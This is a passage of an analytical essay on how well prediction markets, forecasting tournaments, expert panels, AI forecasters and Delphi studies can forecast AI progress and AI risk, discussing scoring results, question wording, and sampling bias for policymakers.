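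A market may be more useful than a survey because it updates faster. The New York survey takes place about every six weeks, while Kalshi's prices change within the day as news arrives. An AI regulator might value an estimate that responds quickly to a new model, even if it is no more accurate on average than a survey.

Results in other fields vary with what the participants know. *Predicting replicability* (2021) examined forecasts of whether 103 published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Markets were correct for 75 of the findings and surveys for 68. Goel, Reeves and colleagues compared betting markets with opinion polls on thousands of American football games in *Prediction Without Markets*, and found what Dana and colleagues call only a tiny advantage for the markets.

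Prediction markets can also forecast poorly. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, point out that traders are self-selected and typically lack training in epidemiology. A market on AI-assisted attacks might have the same weakness if few security specialists traded in it.

Elections have done the most for the reputation of prediction markets, but a single election is a small sample. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares five markets with three poll-based models of the 2024 US presidential race and concludes that the models were the outliers. But the market prices were not independent of one another, and all eight forecasts concerned the same event, so scoring them every day for a month still tests them against only one result.

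### Citizens' assemblies

None of these experiments included a citizens' assembly, and researchers have hardly scored assemblies for accuracy. Members usually make recommendations, and organisers seldom ask them for probabilities. Organisers of deliberative polls, a related method in which a random sample of citizens discusses an issue, often quiz participants on the facts before and after, and scores usually rise. But someone who has learned how an AI model works may be no better at predicting how criminals will use it.

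The team polls in the Good Judgment Project are perhaps the closest evidence. They show that groups of up to 15 people who were not chosen for their expertise can produce good forecasts by working together, at least when an algorithm combines their answers. However, the forecasters were volunteers who had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of psychological and political tests. Among the traders that Dana and colleagues studied, 80 per cent were men and 70 per cent had postgraduate training. Both groups are very different from an assembly chosen to resemble the population.

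Organisers could test whether an assembly improves its members' forecasts by asking for them before the first briefing and again after the last. Members would give probabilities for several dozen questions that will be settled within a year, such as whether a cyberattack will force a large hospital to turn away patients. People who volunteered but were not selected in the final draw could answer the same questions at home on the same dates. If the members' forecasts improved more than those of the people at home, the briefings and discussion probably helped. If the members became more confident but no more accurate, officials would know to get forecasts elsewhere.

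## Whether anyone's forecasts about AI can be shown to be accurate

Choosing a forecasting method for AI by its track record requires a record on AI. Most of the evidence so far comes from elections, inflation and similar topics, and someone who predicts those well may be poor at predicting AI. Researchers have collected thousands of forecasts about AI since 2022, and the outcomes of some are now known. Most of the forecasts about AI's abilities with known outcomes were too low, including those by people with excellent records on other subjects. Forecasts of rare disasters matter more for safety policy, but nobody has yet found a way to show whose are accurate.

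### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Eighty were superforecasters, who had made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded participants for accurate predictions and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

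By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute published the first scores. Four of the outcomes were advances in AI. Language models did far better than participants had expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). In July 2025, AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. The probabilities below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, and the Brier scores are calculated from them.

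| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Result on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Result on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

On the olympiad question, the superforecasters' score is (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' is (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. Both are close to 1, the worst possible score. A forecaster who answered 50 per cent on all four questions would have scored 0.25.

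The experts did better on AI, but this may not show that they understood it better. The table includes only advances that happened, so it favours anyone inclined to expect breakthroughs. The experts also expected more from climate technology than the superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Experts may tend to expect rapid progress in their own fields, which happened in AI but not in carbon capture. The four AI results are also weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind them all.

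Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could explain. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the third percentile of participants.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. This makes them a poor source of warnings, since a rule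 that always predicts no new kind of cyberattack will be accurate until the first one occurs, but will fail to predict it.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The tournament's most important result for policy is that participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had little relation to how worried they were about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute compared their accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero and not statistically significant.

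Hanson and Tetlock's case for listening to people with good records depends on accuracy on one kind of question being informative about accuracy on another. A ministry that wants to know next year's test scores can look at who predicted this year's. But the main reason for restricting powerful AI models is the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and no forecaster has a record on that. If the most accurate participants had agreed that the risk was small, officials would have had some reason to discount the alarming estimates. But they disagreed, so officials can cite forecasters with good short-run scores in support of either high or low estimates.

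Despite this result, short-run skill could still help with long-run questions, because a modest link would be hard to detect with only 38 questions and participants of similar ability. Another possibility is that the two tasks need different skills, since continuing a trend works well over three years but is little help in forecasting a machine that nobody has built.

Waiting for more data would take far too long. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent a year and another puts it at 0.1 per cent. A year without a catastrophe is only about 1.009 times as likely (0.999/0.99) if the second forecaster is right, so it would take about 254 such years for the evidence to favour the second forecaster by ten to one. A single catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by the same margin, but policymakers would then learn whose advice to trust too late to prevent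 it.

Intermediate questions could help if people who disagree about the long run also disagree about nearer events. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent. If Bostrom does not affirm it, both groups will get near-perfect scores, below 0.01, and officials will have learned little about which group to believe.

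### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now surveys experts about AI every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. About 60 superforecasters and more than 1,000 members of the public answer the same questions. Participants also give written reasons, and the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys.

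The public generally expects slower progress than experts. The median expert predicted that AI would assist with 18 per cent of US working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public predicted 10 per cent. On FrontierMath, a test of problems that might take a doctoral student several days, the experts' forecast for 2030 was 75 per cent and the public's was 50 per cent. To check whether careless answers explained the gap, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly. Neither group consistently expected more progress than the other.

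Forecasts differed little between kinds of experts. People at AI companies made much the same forecasts as economists, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts. But people within each group disagreed widely. A government that wants a representative range of expert opinion on AI therefore gains little by balancing professions, and would do better to recruit people known to disagree.

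The institute at first misreported one of the panel's headline results. It described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and reported that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of the rapid one. But the survey had asked experts to forecast what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert who was certain that the vote would split 40 per cent for moderate progress and 30 per cent for each of the others would answer 30 for "rapid", despite being sure that it would not come first. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording to say that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. A minister reading the original wording could easily have mistaken the figure for a measure of risk.

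### Early results from the panel

Several of the panel's forecasts about AI's abilities are already out of date. The table combines the institute's results with a comparison from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The third row gives the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. This measure comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

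| Subject | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a programming test | Experts, late 2025: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| METR's 80 per cent measure | Experts, spring 2026: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

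The programming result is less dramatic than it looks. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had only 15 problems and the new model solved five of them. Solving one more or one fewer would have changed its score by almost seven percentage points. The METR result came out three days before the survey closed, so some panellists may have forecast it only shortly before it appeared.

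Todd is a member of the panel and chose which forecasts to check, so this is not a full scoring. Still, the errors were all in the same direction. Todd finds that company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and that their forecasts would have been quite accurate if readers had allowed six to 18 months for anything the leaders promised in six. Heavily discounting their forecasts of AI's abilities was a mistake over this period, though there is good reason to discount what they say, since they profit when investors expect rapid progress.

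Forecasts of AI's wider effects have been more accurate. Most forecasters did not expect large changes in national output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that none has appeared. Officials therefore can't correct the panel's forecasts by assuming that everything will happen sooner than predicted.

Economic policy depends most on the forecasts that will be hardest to check. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked five groups about the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They found that experts disagreed mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less over how soon it would arrive. Researchers can use test scores to check forecasts of AI's abilities within a year or two, but not to check whether a very capable system would put 10 million Americans out of work by 2050.

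### A forecast about the Millennium Prize problems

Even a forecast about mathematics can be hard to score. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers 1 million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and mathematicians had solved only one when the panel was surveyed in August and September 2025. The median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) put the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another at 10 per cent by the end of 2027, 20 per cent by the end of 2030 and 60 per cent by the end of 2040.

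AI solved a Millennium Prize problem about a year later. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof by an internal AI system that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a version that a computer can check step by step. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Both solutions came more than a year before the first deadline.

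Yet the forecast for 2027 may still be judged accurate. Under the survey's rules, the answer is "yes" only if credible reports from the Clay institute say that AI found a solution or gave substantial help. To count as substantial help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay institute's own conditions for recognising a solution include publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so a proof that first appeared in September 2026 can't meet them before September 2028.

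In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that after finding the two-year rule, he put the probability for 2027 at only 2 per cent, although he gave 40 per cent for 2030 and 80 per cent for 2040. The table shows how the same forecasts would score under each reading of the rules.

| Deadline | Median expert: score if "yes" | Median expert: score if "no" | Mayland: score if "yes" | Mayland: score if "no" |
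|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.96 | Under 0.001 |
| End of 2030 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| End of 2040 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The survey's wording is looser than the prize rules, since it asks for credible reports and does not mention an award. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" but leaves the prize to an "unhurried" evaluation. The institute's earlier *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the Navier–Stokes problem as having "apparently been settled". The Forecasting Research Institute could reasonably decide either way on whether these statements meet the survey's criterion.

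The two-year rule does not fully account for the experts' low forecasts. A solution could appear as late as 2028 and still meet the 2030 deadline, but the median expert gave only a 20 per cent chance of the deadline being met. The delay should hardly matter for the 2040 deadline, yet a quarter of the experts gave 30 per cent or less. In their written reasons, many experts doubted whether current AI could produce the necessary new ideas. Those with higher forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested in January 2025 that a solution might be a year or a year and a half away. He was nearly right about the date, but the solution came from a rival company.

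The practical lesson for governments is to ask about a capability and its official recognition separately. A ministry preparing for AI that can do original mathematics needed to know when a proof would exist, but the panel's 10 per cent forecast also depended on how quickly a prize committee works.

### How wording moved forecasts by decades

Older surveys show the same sensitivity on a larger scale. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Others estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50 per cent only in 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task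 could do every occupation. The second date should therefore have been no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

A government could have used the same experts to argue that full automation was one generation away or nearly four. No one can tell which wording of the question produced the better forecast until one of those dates is close. AI researchers were plainly wrong on a narrower question. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than 1,000 of them gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than two years.

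### Timelines and major risks in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers to longer-range questions in a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on almost all the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median forecast date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

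"AGI by 2050" would be a misleading summary of the experts' answers, which imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by that date (half of 80 per cent). The panel also resolves the question by vote, so a good score would show skill at predicting what panellists will come to believe.

The same survey repeated a 2025 question about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity counts as 8. Among people who answered both times, the average expert forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the average superforecaster forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who have good forecasting records, therefore moved closer to the experts. Revising a forecast after being surprised is sensible, but the change can't show that the new figure is right.

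The next survey, in May and June, covered major risks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. The financial threshold is a hundred times the one in the California and New York laws, so legislators could not use these figures to estimate how often a "catastrophe" as those laws define it would occur.

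Panellists also estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress up to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress up to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

At most one row can ever be tested, because progress can't be both slow and rapid. No one will therefore be able to check the experts' view that rapid progress would make such a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. Officials can still learn from these forecasts that a group of well-informed people, who disagree about much else, would be considerably more worried if AI advanced quickly. But the forecasts are not grounds for treating 10 per cent as a measured quantity, like the failure rate of a machine.

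On another question, experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models. An official using the forecast to judge how willing governments are to intervene would probably have counted it.

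The risk survey included some forecasts that can soon be checked. Cybercrime losses reported to the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion. A regulator worried about AI-assisted attacks could ask such questions every year to build a record of each forecaster's accuracy. That record would leave out attacks that victims never report and would not identify who understands the rarest and worst attacks, but it would be far more relevant than a record of forecasting elections.

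### Markets and Metaculus

Prediction markets and forecasting websites offer many live forecasts about AI, but scored results are much scarcer. A live forecast shows what people believe, but its accuracy can't be checked until the question is resolved. *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, had drawn forecasts from 230 people by November 2025, with a combined answer of 38 per cent. If the site decides that AI solved the next problem, that forecast will have a squared error of about 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 per cent.

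A stricter question on Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), requires the AI to work independently and its proof to appear in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal. The median forecast was December 2035, but only 17 people had contributed. They gave a 26.5 per cent chance that an AI would do this before 2030.

These forecasts can't be compared directly with the panel's. The first Metaculus question is about who will solve the next problem, whenever that happens, while the panel had to give probabilities for fixed dates. A fair comparison between a market and an expert survey on AI would put the same questions to both on the same day, as Dana and colleagues did for other subjects. It would need dozens of questions, because a few surprises in mathematics could decide the result if there were only a few.

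### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems may soon offer governments an alternative to both. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores AI systems on questions about the future and compares them with superforecasters. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (Good Judgment, 2026) describes an early 2026 survey in which the panel's superforecasters expected AI to beat them on this test by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that "parity" here means the test could not statistically distinguish the best AI systems from superforecasters. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had thought a year earlier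 that the best models could not compete.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and now answer different questions. The institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where a system with quick access to figures has an advantage. Good Judgment has a commercial reason to defend human forecasters, but the objections are sound, and some panellists had raised them before the result.

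More direct contests also show a small gap between AI systems and professional forecasters. Metaculus has matched teams of AI systems against professionals on the same questions since 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team was 20 points behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. A team of the ten best AI systems was almost level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 was 12 points behind.

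Prediction markets remain hard to beat. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters are given the current market price and can copy it. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 had done worse than that price, and that none had reliably done better after allowing for the number of comparisons. This allowance is needed because, among 527 forecasters exactly as good as the market, about 26 would differ from it at the 5 per cent significance level by luck. AI forecasts may still be useful alongside market prices. The system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) was less accurate than market prices on its own, but combining the two produced better forecasts than the prices alone.

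For AI policy, the main attraction of an AI system is that it can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, including ones too obscure to attract traders, so a regulator could ask it about every new model. But its scores on sport and share prices, like a superforecaster's, are little evidence of how accurately it forecasts long-run AI risk. Testing it on past events doesn't solve this. *AI forecasting in 2026* is sceptical of claims based on questions with known answers, because information about the outcome can leak into the system's research. A fair test needs questions that nobody can answer yet, so an AI system's forecast of cybercrime losses for 2031 can't be scored until the FBI publishes its figures.

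## What Delphi panels on AI risk and policy can and cannot establish

Nobody can yet score forecasts of AI disasters, so officials may look for agreement among experts instead. A Delphi panel seems well suited to this because its members can revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Two recent panels, one on AI risks and one on European AI policy, are good evidence of what people who work in these fields believe, but much weaker evidence of how large the risks are or which policies are right.

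### The MIT panel's estimates

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for the larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They surveyed the experts in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

The study covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. For each risk they said they knew about, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. Someone who expected serious trouble but probably no disaster might put 50 points on "severe" and five on "catastrophic". Panellists did this twice, first assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risk ("business as usual"), then assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective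 efforts.

Under business as usual, the panellists' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks they rated most severe overall.

| Risk | Panellists claiming expertise | Catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Catastrophe by 2030, pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
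| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI "race") | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The five risks are nearly tied, with average severity ranging only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Readers also cannot combine the risks' probabilities as if they were independent, because the risks overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon could count under both of the first two rows, and a race between developers might be why it was on sale. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent, but that calculation does not apply to overlapping risks. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn against inferring one.

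A government can't use the last column to estimate how much any particular law would help. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, so one expert may have imagined compulsory safety tests and another a voluntary code. One panellist wondered how much of the difference between the two scenarios came from people's habit of adjusting by a round number, such as five or ten points.

### What counts as a catastrophe

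The harm scale covers ten areas, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms. The table gives three of them.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
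| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Panellists could count a harm as catastrophic based on its effects in any one area, such as money. *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (Axios, 2026) reported that experts saw a one-in-five chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing damage that "could kill millions", but a panellist might have been thinking only of financial losses.

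The scale also puts 1 million deaths at the same level as a loss of 100 billion dollars, which values a death at 100,000 dollars. The thresholds in the California and New York laws imply 20 million dollars per person killed or seriously injured. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across areas of harm. They originally set the financial threshold for catastrophe at 10 billion dollars, but raised it after a trial with six experts because some existing harms exceeded that figure every year. They did not change the "severe" level, so a loss of 50 billion dollars fits no level on the scale.

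Panellists read the financial threshold in different ways. In several written comments, panellists treated losses of 20 billion dollars a year as catastrophic, which makes sense if losses accumulate over five years. They argued that, on that reading, scams and cyberattacks have already reached the top level. Another panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning 100,000 dollars each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing.

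Such differences can change an average greatly. Suppose one panellist in ten counts accumulated losses and gives a catastrophe a probability of 100 per cent, while the other nine imagine a single disaster and give it 2 per cent. The median would be 2 per cent, but the average would be 11.8 per cent, enough to add it to the 18 risks even though nine-tenths of the panel think a disaster very unlikely.

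### The gap between the panel and the tournament

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, compared with their panel's 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities. They attribute the gap at least partly to definitions, since the tournament estimates are for an event that kills about a tenth of humanity.

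The expert forecasting panel described in the previous section offers a rough check on the effect of definitions, because the same group answered both kinds of question in 2026. Its median estimate was 62 per cent for an event causing at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050, which is about 18 per cent in any five years if the risk is spread evenly. Its medians for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 were 0.08 and 1 per cent, depending on how fast AI advanced. The five-year estimate under the broader definition was therefore roughly 18 to 225 times as high. The risk probably won't be spread evenly, and 50 deaths is a much lower bar than a million. Even so, definitions could account for most of the gap between the MIT panel and the higher tournament figure.

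The choice of panellists can make just as large a difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people brought together because they disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. If each panellist gave their group's estimate, a panel with three concerned members for every sceptic would average about 15 per cent, and one with the reverse ratio would average about 5 per cent.

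Determining exactly how much of the MIT gap comes from each source would require putting both definitions to the same panellists. Saeri and colleagues find their figures broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but this is a loose test because an estimate of 20 per cent would pass if the platforms' figure were anything above 2 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues also describe the figures as summaries of expert belief, and 10 per cent as a reference level with no special standing. But their policy argument compares the figures with safety standards. They say many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and MIT Sloan, the university's business school, describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds". The frameworks they cite include American guidelines on dam safety.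 Engineers can inspect a dam and study the record of similar dams that failed, but the AI panel had no such record for most of its worst cases. Its estimates may justify precautions, since a small chance of a million deaths is serious, but they do not show that AI has crossed a measured safety limit.

### Who joined the panel

To recruit experts, the researchers emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached people through professional networks, and posted a public form where experts could nominate themselves. They could track responses only for the database and the nominated colleagues. Of the 826 people invited through those two channels, 163 (20 per cent) completed the survey.

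A low response rate biases the results if those who reply think differently from those who don't, and a long survey about AI risk probably appeals most to people who are worried about it. Suppose half of the 826 people invited would give a certain catastrophe a 16 per cent chance and half would give it 1 per cent, so the true average is 8.5 per cent. If 30 per cent of the worried half reply and 10 per cent of the others do, about 165 people take part, which is close to the real number. Their average is about 12 per cent, which puts the risk above the 10 per cent line only because of who answered.

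Self-nomination and the entry requirements could both strengthen this effect. Nearly all the panellists had worked on AI risk for at least two years. A separate survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Because the survey was taken at one moment, it can't show whether people become worried as they learn more, in which case a panel of specialists is better informed, or whether worried people choose to study safety.

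Panellists rated only risks in their own fields, so people who had chosen to work on a danger judged how bad it was. Only 34 claimed expertise in environmental harm, yet it was one of five risks whose estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent with pragmatic efforts. Restricting ratings this way is reasonable because a specialist in privacy may know little about biological weapons. But it also means that a different group rated each of the 24 risks, so the estimates for two risks may differ because different people made them.

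On one question, every panellist chose from all 24 risks up to three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent of panellists, and power centralisation came second. Both also ranked near the top for severity. But overreliance on AI ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity, so the order of priorities depends partly on who answers and what they are asked.

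### Agreement about facts and about blame

Saeri and colleagues formally tested for consensus on how vulnerable various groups are to each risk and how responsible each group is for dealing with it, but not on the catastrophe figures. Panellists rated vulnerability and responsibility from 1 to 5. Consensus required at least 90 per cent of the ratings to fall within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to fall exactly on it.

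A supplement to the paper gives the second figure as 50 per cent, which could change whether a panel counts as reaching consensus. If 11 of 20 panellists choose 4, five choose 5 and four choose 3, everyone is within a point of the median and 55 per cent are on it, which meets the supplement's rule but not the main paper's.

The researchers did not test for agreement on severity because each panellist had spread probability over five levels, and reducing that to one level would hide the panellist's uncertainty. This is a sound reason, but it means that the study's most quoted result is an average that was never tested for agreement. It would probably have failed such a test, since Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely the worst outcomes were. Publishing the share of experts who gave each catastrophe a probability of at least 10 per cent would show whether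 the averages reflect a common view or a worried minority.

Panellists agreed more about vulnerability and responsibility, at least at the top of the scale. They reached consensus on 81 per cent of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. The consensus rule may explain part of this difference. Since 5 is the highest rating, a median of 5 means that at least half the panel chose it, which nearly satisfies the rule's second condition.

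Panellists mostly rated AI users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues think disagreement about vulnerability is largely factual, because better evidence could in principle show who is exposed to which risks, but that disagreement about responsibility is largely about values. More data would not show, for instance, whether a company that rents out computing power should be responsible for what its customers' AI systems do to one another.

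The distinction is useful to a government that wants to leave facts to experts and values to citizens, though the panellists' comments show that it is not clear-cut. Some panellists disagreed about what "vulnerability" means. One expert rated users lower because they suffer when someone attacks an AI system but are not exposed to the attack itself. The responsibility rating combined whether a group ought to act, whether it is able to, and how far it causes the harm, and the last two are largely factual. A panellist who gives regulators a 2 may think they have no duty to act or that they lack the staff, and a minister would need to respond differently in each case.

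Two comments illustrate the disagreement over values. One panellist compared AI to a knife and argued that blaming the maker for stabbings would only lead to blunt knives. Another said that calling regulators responsible for AI fraud was like calling judges responsible for crime. A citizens' assembly could weigh both arguments, since neither requires technical knowledge. The panel also had few members from the groups it held most responsible. Among those who named their type of employer, 4 per cent worked for leading AI companies and 5 per cent for governments. This makes the panel's broad agreement on its verdict less impressive, though it doesn't make the verdict wrong.

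### A panel designed to find disagreement

A Policy Delphi is based on the premise that a policy question may have no single correct answer. The organiser tries to bring out the full range of positions and the reasons for each. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Finnish think tank Demos Helsinki, used one to examine the future of European AI rules. The researchers invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first questionnaire in April and May 2024, and 19 answered the second in May and June. Twelve people answered both, so the panel had 29 members.

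Ojanen and colleagues used the first round to find out which issues mattered, then used the second to ask new questions about specific policies instead of asking anyone to revise an earlier answer. They let new experts join and described the earlier results only in general terms. This departs from normal Delphi practice, but it suited the study's aim of finding variety.

In the first round, experts rated how likely and how desirable various developments were, each from 1 to 5. The table gives average ratings.

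| Development | Likely | Desirable |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves too fast for governments over the next ten years, leaving gaps in the rules | 4.18 | 1.67 |
| Strong global AI governance exists by 2030 | 2.91 | 4.38 |
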